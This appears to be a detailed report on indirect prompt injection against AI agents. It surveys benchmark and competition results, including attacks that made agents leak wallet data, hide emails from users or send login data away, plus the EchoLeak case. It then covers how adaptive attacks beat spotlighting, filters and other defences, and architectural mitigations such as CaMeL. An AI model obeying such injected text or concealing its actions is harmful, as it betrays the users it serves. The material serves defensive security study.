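For LivePI, last updated in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues used a working copy of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. They chose this over a simulation, which can leave out details that matter in a real installation, such as how chat software labels a stranger's message. They gave the agent a browser, local files, test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

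Each test case combined a channel, a way of presenting the attack and a goal. The five goals were to send out wallet information, forward a summary of private email, switch off the firewall, run the attacker's script and transfer cryptocurrency. The 12 ways of presenting an attack included hiding the goal at the end of an ordinary checklist and inventing a record of earlier approvals. Of the 420 possible combinations, 169 were feasible. GPT-5.3 judged each run, and the researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records and changed settings where an attack should have left traces.

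The table gives the attack success rates, with the three chat services combined. "Gist" refers to public text posts on GitHub that the agent read through its web tool.

| Channel (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repository links (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
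| Local documents (50) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 12% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Gist (50) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 29.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 16.6% |

Attacks succeeded most often through group chat, at least partly because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the role meant for the user, while it labeled tool results as tool results. The attacks worked even though the attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. Replacing the model made no difference, so a fix would have to start with how OpenClaw labels these messages.

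Attacks through repository links succeeded almost as often, though four cases are too few for a reliable rate. These attacks also differ from the others because the harmful behaviour is in code that the agent fetches and runs. They can work whenever the model runs a stranger's program, as people also do, even if it never mistakes a sentence for an instruction.

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 times: 15 in group chats, two through repository links and one through email. Without the group chats, the success rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%. If all five rows of the table had equal weight, it would be about 30%. When choosing a model for an agent that reads email but never joins a group chat, the email row is a better guide than the total.

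Small differences between models also deserve little weight. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and even a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% if the cases are like random draws. The judge, GPT-5.3, is also from the same family as one of the models it judged.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that could allow a tool call, block it or hold it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules held or blocked only 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules to protect the resources their attacks targeted, and those rules did not cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. The finding that no attack succeeded also depends on the reviewer rejecting every malicious call.

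### Competitions with paid attackers

LivePI's attackers had to choose their texts in advance. In a red-teaming competition, people try to break a system for prize money and can rewrite an attack each time it fails. In the largest recent competition on indirect injection, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

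Each of the 41 scenarios supplied a conversation up to the point where fetched data arrived, and the participant wrote one part of that data. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The participant writes the text of a marketing message that must make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden to count as successful. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Requiring concealment is realistic because many users read only the reply, but it makes the rates lower than under AgentDojo's rules, which don't require it.

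Attacks succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, for Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 4.8% for agents that called tools, 3.1% for those that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for those that wrote code. A model's score on a difficult science test was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

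The researchers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, but that seems too strong. They chose the term because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and real attackers seldom know so much. However, the average also includes beginners' failed attempts, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the results. One participant produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, using nearly the same template each time. An attacker that skilled could well beat the average.

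Attacks that worked on a more resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

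*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports much higher success rates from an earlier competition: 27.1% for indirect injection, 5.7% for direct, and 12.7% overall. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The 12.7% can't be a share of all attempts, because the paper also counts just over 62,000 successes, which is about 3.4% of 1.8 million.

The 2026 competition helps to explain the gap. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Both percentages are very close to those of the earlier competition, which probably calculated its published rates from something like submissions. The difference between 27.1% and 8.5% therefore comes mostly from different denominators and doesn't show that models became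 three times safer.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for the lowest and highest rates in the 2026 competition.

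| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

This is why a rate that would be excellent for a spam filter can be poor for an agent with access to a bank account. The numbers are only rough because real attempts are rarely independent.

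One reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87% on the vulnerable half and zero on the rest, or about 43% overall. Putting the 1% average into the formula gives 63%. Whenever success rates vary between tasks, using the average overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed.

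The competition results fit this pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but participants succeeded in only 13. The uneven spread of attempts explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

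Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show more directly that repeated attempts help an attacker a great deal, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to VentureBeat, when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% by the tenth. The measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards.

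The formula can also err in the other direction, because it assumes that p stays the same, whereas a person who sees why an attack failed can improve it. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models rose more steeply after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found a template that worked and were reusing it. A defender can also lower p by blocking the sender after the first few suspicious emails.

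If an attacker resends the same text instead of writing a new attack, only randomness in the agent's behaviour can change the result. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. Even on the more resistant Claude and GPT models, reruns succeeded only 50% of the time or somewhat more. Testing each case once, as LivePI does, can therefore miss attacks that would have worked on a second try.

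### Results in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. It is often where injection results for the model first appear, and the developer can test the model with and without its own safeguards.

Injection success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 vary widely by setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, compared with a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt through a graphical interface. LivePI's overall rate for the same model was 10.7%. All three figures can be accurate, but none is a general success rate for attacks on the model.

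Later cards report improvements. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2026 competition. In a summary of the same card, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing and technology agency, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the system under test.

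The testers made 200 attempts per scenario, so it matters whether the 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 56%. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer. Either way, the fivefold reduction is a real improvement, and it is better evidence than a comparison between two developers' cards because the test method stayed the same.

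TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and external content. Results from the 2025 competition followed the same order. The higher rates are more relevant to a user who connects an agent to a mailbox.

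The newest system cards date from November 2026. Anthropic's covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a section on prompt injection in agentic systems. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. Each developer chooses its own attackers, tasks and safeguards, so the same headline rate in two cards may come from quite different tests.

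### Tools that pass on outsiders' text

Success rates describe what happens after hostile text reaches the model. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied which MCP tools would deliver such text. They sampled up to ten tools from each of 20 widely used open-source servers, for a total of 177 tools. Twelve of the servers were maintained by the company whose service they connect to.

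Their program, MCPSec, used a language model to infer where each tool's data might come from and in what form it would reach the model calling the tool. It based this on the tool's name, description and arguments, without running the servers or reading their code. For instance, a tool that returns the comments on a bug report almost certainly passes on text that strangers wrote. MCPSec flagged 143 tools this way, at an average cost of $1.65 per server.

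The researchers then used controlled tests to confirm vulnerabilities in 95 of the 177 tools, or 54%. MCPSec had flagged 94 of the 95. The other 82 tools aren't necessarily safe, because the researchers couldn't test some of them for ethical or practical reasons. It's also unclear how many of MCPSec's remaining 49 flags were false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues count a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text can pass through it to the model in a form that could work as an instruction. They don't require any model to obey, since that depends on the model and the wording of the attack. By this definition, a tool that fetches web pages is vulnerable because it passes their text to the model. The 54% therefore measures exposure, and multiplying it by an attack success rate from another test would not give a meaningful estimate of risk.

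The figure is also a share of tools, and the sample was not meant to represent all servers. It consists of 20 popular servers that all read external data. The official MCP registry listed 18,770 servers when the researchers checked, and many may expose more or less than these 20. About 3,000 of the listed servers offered only a remote address, with no published code or package, so outsiders can judge them by little except their descriptions.

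Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 passed on external data unfiltered, five filtered it partly and six filtered it effectively. Other tools were harmless, mostly by accident, because they returned only a count, an identifier or a status code, which left no room for an instruction. Zhang and colleagues recommend deliberately limiting output in this way wherever the task doesn't need the full text.

They also carried out one complete attack. They gave a locally hosted agent the official, unmodified server for controlling the Chrome browser and stored invented login data in the browser. They then made an ordinary request, asking the agent to summarise a page. The agent followed an instruction in the page and sent the login data to another machine.

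### Demonstrations and attacks in use

All the results so far come from people who attacked their own test systems or had permission to attack someone else's. They show what is possible, but working out how many real users suffer such attacks also requires knowing how much hostile text real agents read, and there is much less evidence about that.

EchoLeak, probably the best-known case in a commercial product, was a demonstration. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents, and the email's text led the model to put private data into the address of an image. The employee's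 browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions because it read like a message to a human colleague. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. EchoLeak shows that all three conditions for a leak can exist in a commercial product that already has a defence against injection.

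Injection attempts do occur outside research. Microsoft's example of an instruction hidden in an HTML comment came from a public code repository, and in October 2026 the company Forever Security reported planted AGENTS.md files. Software projects use this file to give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run tests. Agents are supposed to follow the file but only read an email, so a planted file has an advantage over text in an email. Still, finding a planted file doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

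The same caution applies to the detection counts that security companies publish. These usually show how often a product flagged something that looked like an injection. They can include attacks the product blocked, harmless text that resembles an attack, and pages researchers put up as tests. If a thousand agents fetch one hostile page, the count may be one or a thousand, depending on whether the company counts pages or events. A total can also rise because the company has more customers or a more sensitive detector.

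If hostile pages are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they would for a scanner of tool descriptions. A company's total number of alerts is useful to readers only if the company also reports how many its analysts confirmed and how many documents it scanned.

Counts of known victims err in the opposite direction, because they miss attacks that nobody notices. In the 2026 competition, an attack usually succeeded only if the assistant's reply to the user looked normal, and participants managed this thousands of times. A real victim who received such a reply would have nothing to report. They might later notice only a missed deadline or an unexplained payment, and few people would trace either to a marketing email their assistant had read.

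## What web forms taught about separating data from instructions

Indirect injection works because a model receives its user's request and a stranger's text in the same input. Web developers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when sites began to pass visitors' text to other programs. They eventually found reliable remedies for most of the resulting flaws. Security specialists disagree about whether similar remedies could work for language models.

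### Scripts that passed input to a shell

Early websites handled forms with scripts that used the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a standard way for a web server to start a program, give it what the visitor typed, and send back its output as a page. *The World Wide Web Security FAQ* describes these scripts as miniature servers that needed as much care as any other server. For many web authors, they were a first attempt at network programming.

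*Safe CGI Programming* (Phillips, 1995) illustrates a typical mistake with an invented programmer, Foo, who wants visitors to email her from a web page. Foo has several addresses, so she puts the current one in the form, where she can change it without editing the script. The script adds the address to a command line and passes that line to the shell, the program that runs commands on a Unix computer. Foo assumes that every request will come from her own form. An attacker copies the form, replaces the address with text that the shell treats as a command, and breaks into the machine.

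Phillips sums up the lesson as "Never trust input data" and offers two remedies. The script can keep the data away from the shell, for instance by starting the mail program directly, or it can check the data first. He considers checking against a list of permitted characters safer than checking against a list of forbidden ones. He also provides a list of forbidden characters, which he believes is complete but can't confirm. The list omits the newline, the character that ends a line of text.

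Two popular web servers, NCSA and Apache, came with an example script named phf, which looked people up in a directory by putting the visitor's text into a shell command. A filter first neutralised a list of dangerous characters, but the list didn't include the newline, which also separates commands. In March 1996, CERT/CC (1996), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, reprinted an Australian warning that attackers were already exploiting this flaw. Some sites had installed phf by default and didn't need it. Other scripts that relied on the same filter were also vulnerable, and their owners had to recompile each one.

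CERT/CC's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) reproduces the code. A programmer had left the comment "oops", dated 22 February 1994, beside one call to the filter, so somebody had probably patched that spot before. CERT/CC recommends permitting only characters that the programmer is certain the program can handle, and advises against filtering out bad ones.

### Prices in hidden form fields

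A hidden field is part of a web form that the browser doesn't display but sends back with the rest. On 1 February 2000, ISS's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* listed eleven products that kept an item's price in such a field. A customer could save the page, change the price, and submit the form, and the shop would record the new price as genuine. Several products tried to check which site the form had come from, but they accepted requests that omitted this information, and a customer could also fake it.

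One vendor had finished securing its product by then, seven had made changes, and three had offered no fix. The seven included the maker of Cart32. In May, Levy (2000) wrote on the security mailing list Bugtraq that a newly reported hole in Cart32 was the same or a similar flaw, although ISS hadn't given enough detail for him to be sure.

The simplest remedy is for the shop to look up the price itself. ISS also recommended a technique that Lincoln Stein had published in 1998. The shop computes a fingerprint from the form's data and a secret key k, and sends it along with the form:

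t = H(k, data)

When the form comes back, the shop recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the form. A customer can change the price but can't compute the matching fingerprint without the secret key k. This works because the shop wrote the data and only needs to know that it has come back unchanged. The check wouldn't help an agent decide whether a stranger's web page is safe to read.

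The shops' mistake was trusting a value that the customer controlled, rather than treating data as a command. An MCP server can make the same mistake. The model fills in a tool's arguments, and hostile text may influence the model, so a server shouldn't rely on an argument for an item's price or the caller's identity. Of all the early web flaws, this one has the remedy that transfers most easily, because the server can look up or verify the value without involving the model.

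### SQL injection and the name O'Brien

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A staff directory might build each query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name the visitor typed. For Smith, the result is a valid command, with quotation marks showing where the name starts and ends:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

For O'Brien, the same code produces this:

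```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It takes the name to be "O", tries to interpret the rest as more SQL, and reports an error. An ordinary name has changed the structure of the command. An attacker can choose text that makes the leftover part valid SQL, which the database will then run.

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), a hacker's article published in the online magazine Phrack on Christmas Day, described SQL injection. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one request, so a visitor could add a command to the one the site sent. According to the article, a colleague had reported this to Microsoft and was told it was "not a problem". The attacker didn't need a database password, because the website had already logged in, and a firewall that let the site's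 queries through would let the extra command through too. The website was a confused deputy, like an agent that calls a tool with its user's token.

One kind of Microsoft script was already partly protected because it doubled every apostrophe, which tells the database to treat it as an ordinary character. The name O'Brien would have caused no trouble. But SQL doesn't put quotation marks around numbers, so a visitor could still add a command in a field meant for a phone number. After listing several checks, rain.forest.puppy recommended the better solution of passing the visitor's input to the database separately, as a parameter.

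In a parameterised query, the developer writes the whole command in advance and leaves a placeholder for the value:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE name = ?
```

The application sends the name alongside the command. The database never interprets the name as SQL and looks only for a row that contains exactly that text. It finds O'Brien if he works there. If a visitor submits an entire SQL command as a name, the database searches for an employee with that name. *SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), a textbook chapter, also uses O'Brien to show why banning punctuation is a poor alternative, since some real names contain it.

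A parameter's placeholder can't stand for the name of a table or column or for the sort order, according to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. These determine what the command does. If they have to depend on a visitor's input, OWASP advises developers to match the input against a fixed list of permitted choices.

### Scripts in other people's pages

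Web pages combine text with tags and scripts that the browser acts on. If a forum shows messages exactly as visitors wrote them, one visitor can post a script that runs in every reader's browser. Forums had guarded against this for years when CERT/CC published *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* in 2000, but many other sites had overlooked a less obvious route, in which a user clicks a link containing the attacker's script and unknowingly submits it to the site. The site copies the script into its reply, perhaps in a "not found" message, and the browser runs it.

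The script can then read the page, including form fields, and send its contents to the attacker. Browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading another site's pages, but this script appears to belong to the trusted site, which is why people called the attack "cross-site" scripting. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the page does come from the trusted site.

Cross-site scripting is probably the early attack most similar to indirect prompt injection. In both, the user makes an ordinary request, a legitimate service returns text written by a stranger, and software on the user's side acts on that text with the user's access.

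Users could protect themselves by switching off scripts, which also disabled features many needed, or by being careful about links. Neither was a complete solution, and CERT/CC left the real repair to developers. A site can encode its output, for example by writing `<` as `&lt;`, so that the browser displays the character instead of starting a tag. CERT/CC again warned that removing dangerous characters leaves gaps. It knew of no malicious use of the flaw when it published the advisory, whereas attackers were already exploiting phf when CERT/CC warned about it.

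### How far the comparison holds

The NSA wrote in May 2026 that MCP, "much like early web protocols", had a "flexible and underspecified design". The comparison concerns gaps in the specification, which left authentication, logging and token lifetimes largely to developers, and it holds up well. Many CGI authors were beginners who copied example code, and the NSA likewise warns that developers can deploy open-source MCP servers quickly without understanding the risks. The many remote MCP servers without authentication fit the same pattern. However, the NSA was describing the November 2025 specification, and the July revision has tightened the rules on authorization.

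The NSA also claims, less convincingly, that MCP "reverses a familiar interaction pattern" because servers run queries and carry out actions for clients. Web servers have always done that, and an ordinary tool call is a request from a client to a server. Sampling does reverse the roles, but it is now deprecated.

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) survey 105 studies and match each of ten common risks of language-model applications with the nearest traditional web weakness. They compare how the attacker's input enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary fails, and what happens as a result. They describe prompt injection as an evolution of older injection attacks, most closely related to SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

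Three of the criteria support comparing prompt injection to older web attacks. The GitHub leak, for example, resembles cross-site scripting in how the text got in, what boundary it crossed and what it achieved. The processing is different, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because older attacks exploit the syntax of a language and prompt injection exploits the meaning of a text. This difference matters more than the three similarities when looking for a remedy. Parameterised queries and output encoding both work by controlling how a program processes the syntax of its input, and a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence with no special syntax to control.

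The standard catalogue of software weaknesses now has an entry for prompt injection, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used in LLM Prompt Construction". The wording, which follows the entries for SQL injection and cross-site scripting, implies that the input can be properly neutralised. This is possible for a database, but so far not for a model that has to read and use the text.

David C of the UK's NCSC calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous" because language models don't separate data from instructions as databases can. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, and a parameterised query keeps the two separate. A current language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. He concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection. A developer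 who expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may trust a product that only lowers the odds of an attack.

Developers can use placeholders in SQL because they know the command in advance and only a value is missing. With an agent, the model is supposed to work out the command, often from data it has just fetched. Input rarely has to shape the command in SQL, but it does in much of what people use agents for.

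According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. A decade of leaks led to better defaults, and the attack is now "rarely seen in websites". He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers add models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

Other sources dispute this optimistic account of SQL injection. *SQL Injection Attacks* says that the attacks "keep occurring year after year", and OWASP calls the vulnerabilities very common. Neither they nor David C gives figures, and the three may be describing different software, since a new site built with modern libraries is much safer than an old one that nobody maintains. If the attacks are still common, the precedent is even worse than David C suggests. Phrack readers could learn about parameters in 1998, so the attack peaked more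 than a decade after a good remedy was public, and prompt injection doesn't yet have a remedy that good.

The outcome may be better this time. Researchers publicised prompt injection within days of the first demonstrations in 2022, and Microsoft, which had seen no problem with SQL injection in 1998, rated the EchoLeak flaw critical in 2025. A few companies also train most of the widely used models, so one improvement can protect many applications, whereas developers had to fix SQL injection site by site. But hosts and MCP servers come from thousands of developers, much as websites did. The warning is plausible, especially because it applies only to applications whose developers ignore the problem.

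### Attempts to draw the line inside a model

Researchers have nevertheless tried to give models something like the database's separation of data and commands. The simplest approach is to mark the untrusted text, as a technique called spotlighting does, so that the model can treat it differently from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched text to make the model less likely to neglect it. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates as low as 1% with these techniques on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks. David C also recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder. But a mark is only more text in the model's input, and nothing forces the model to treat the marked content differently.

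StruQ, short for structured queries, is closer to the SQL remedy. It uses special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and its developers trained the model to follow only the instruction. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that this depends on the model's ability to maintain the separation, which isn't guaranteed without that training. With the SQL remedy, the database always treats a name entered in a form as data, whatever the name contains.

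A third approach is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with the first version, in 2024. They created artificial examples in which instructions from sources at three levels of trust conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 to obey the most trusted source. The model became more resistant to conflicting instructions from less trusted sources. This method requires the ability to train the model, so developers who rent access to one depend on the vendor to apply it. Vendors have adopted the idea. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a chain of command among sources of instructions.

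A detection filter checks the main model's input or output and blocks anything suspicious, without changing the model itself. It is a separate program, usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. Like the filter in phf, it looks for what is bad, and David C notes that an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. CERT/CC's alternative, a list of what is permitted, is hard to apply to prose because almost any sentence could appear in a legitimate email.

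A list of permitted inputs works when the task doesn't require free text. OWASP advises web developers to convert input to a number, a date or one of a few fixed options wherever they can. An MCP tool that returns only a count follows the same principle.

Two other detectors rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel gives a model the suspicious text along with a request to repeat a secret word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from its task. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the user's request can't have caused them, so MELON flags an injection.

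### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Most of these defences did very well in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that those tests were too easy. Developers had mostly used fixed sets of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adjusted to the defence. The researchers tested 12 published defences by letting the attacker keep revising each attack in response to the results.

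Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and automated attacks beat them in 98% and 100% of cases. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Separates instruction and data, with training | Every case tested |
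| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

MetaSecAlign had reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The researchers used each developer's own test where they could, so they warn against ranking the defences by these figures. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a certain phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to misuse a tool.

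More than 500 people also took part in a competition, producing 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts can't show which defence is strongest without the number of attempts on each. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison slightly favours the participants, since hundreds of them were competing against one program.

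The attackers had two advantages that a criminal might lack: large computing budgets and, after each attempt on a filter, a score showing how likely the filter rated the text to be malicious. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets no such score. The researchers assumed a strong attacker, as is usual in security, because they wanted to know whether each defence was reliable rather than how hard it would be to break. The assumption is also realistic for any filter that an attacker can obtain and practise on in private. Even when it used no information about how MELON worked, the automated attack beat it in 76% of cases.

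Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine notes about company procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate email. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider filters useful against careless attackers, who may well be the majority.

A parameterised query would withstand the same treatment, because the database never interprets a name as SQL, however many an attacker tries. Marking, training and filtering make a successful attack text harder to find but don't rule one out, so the measured success rate depends on how hard somebody searches. Singh and colleagues still call StruQ's approach promising, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that succeeded in every case tested.

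### Newer training methods

These results count against training on a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* points to image recognition, where that approach also failed. Image models became meaningfully more robust only when training kept generating new attacks against them as they improved, and then only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a dataset for training the most capable models to rank instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* increases the number of levels from three to five and treats violations near the top as more serious than those near the bottom. It compares the rule that a tool result must not override the platform's safety policy to "no write up", a rule in older secure systems that stops less trusted sources from altering more trusted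 ones. Ordinary code enforces the rule on every attempt in those systems, whereas a model learns it from examples and may fail to apply it to text unlike them.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026) describes the ranking of instructions as brittle in tests of commercial models, because a model can give more weight to a lower-ranking request than to a higher-ranking instruction. The tests it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 behave.

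The best sign of progress is that successful adaptive attacks on coding tasks fell by a factor of five between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, though the published summary doesn't separate the effect of training from other changes between the two models. A developer still has to decide what the agent may do when an attack succeeds. With a parameterised query, the developer of a staff directory doesn't have to make that decision for the name field.

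## Limiting what a deceived model can do

No training method or filter yet makes a model reliably ignore hostile text, so careful developers assume that some attacks will get through. David C advises concentrating on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the whole system can do. He suggests estimating the possible damage by imagining that the attacker can call the agent's tools directly. If an organisation couldn't tolerate that risk, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

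### Matching privileges to the author of the text

A model processing text from someone should have only that person's privileges, a rule David C takes from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Suppose a stranger emails a user who has an AI assistant. The stranger can't read the user's other mail, see their calendar or send anything from their account. Under the rule, a model with the stranger's message in its context can't do those things either, though it can still summarise the message for the user.

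The rule sometimes allows the model to do more than read. A customer who writes to a shop about a late parcel is entitled to know where it is, so the model may use a tool that looks up only that customer's orders. The shop's software has to fix the customer's identity before the model reads the message, because the message could claim to come from anyone.

The rule is harder to apply when a task needs both a stranger's message and the user's private files. It also doesn't specify how long the restriction should last. One way to avoid both problems is to keep the stranger's text away from the model that has the privileges.

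### Two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process runs as follows:

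1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. It tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

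A hostile email can take over the quarantined model and corrupt its summary, but it can't reach the privileged model, which sends mail. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can check that the answer is one of a few fixed categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to an attacker's website.

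Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then follow its original plan and send the document there, without ever seeing the address.

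### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the untrusted data. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
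send_email(to=address, attachment=find_document(title))
```

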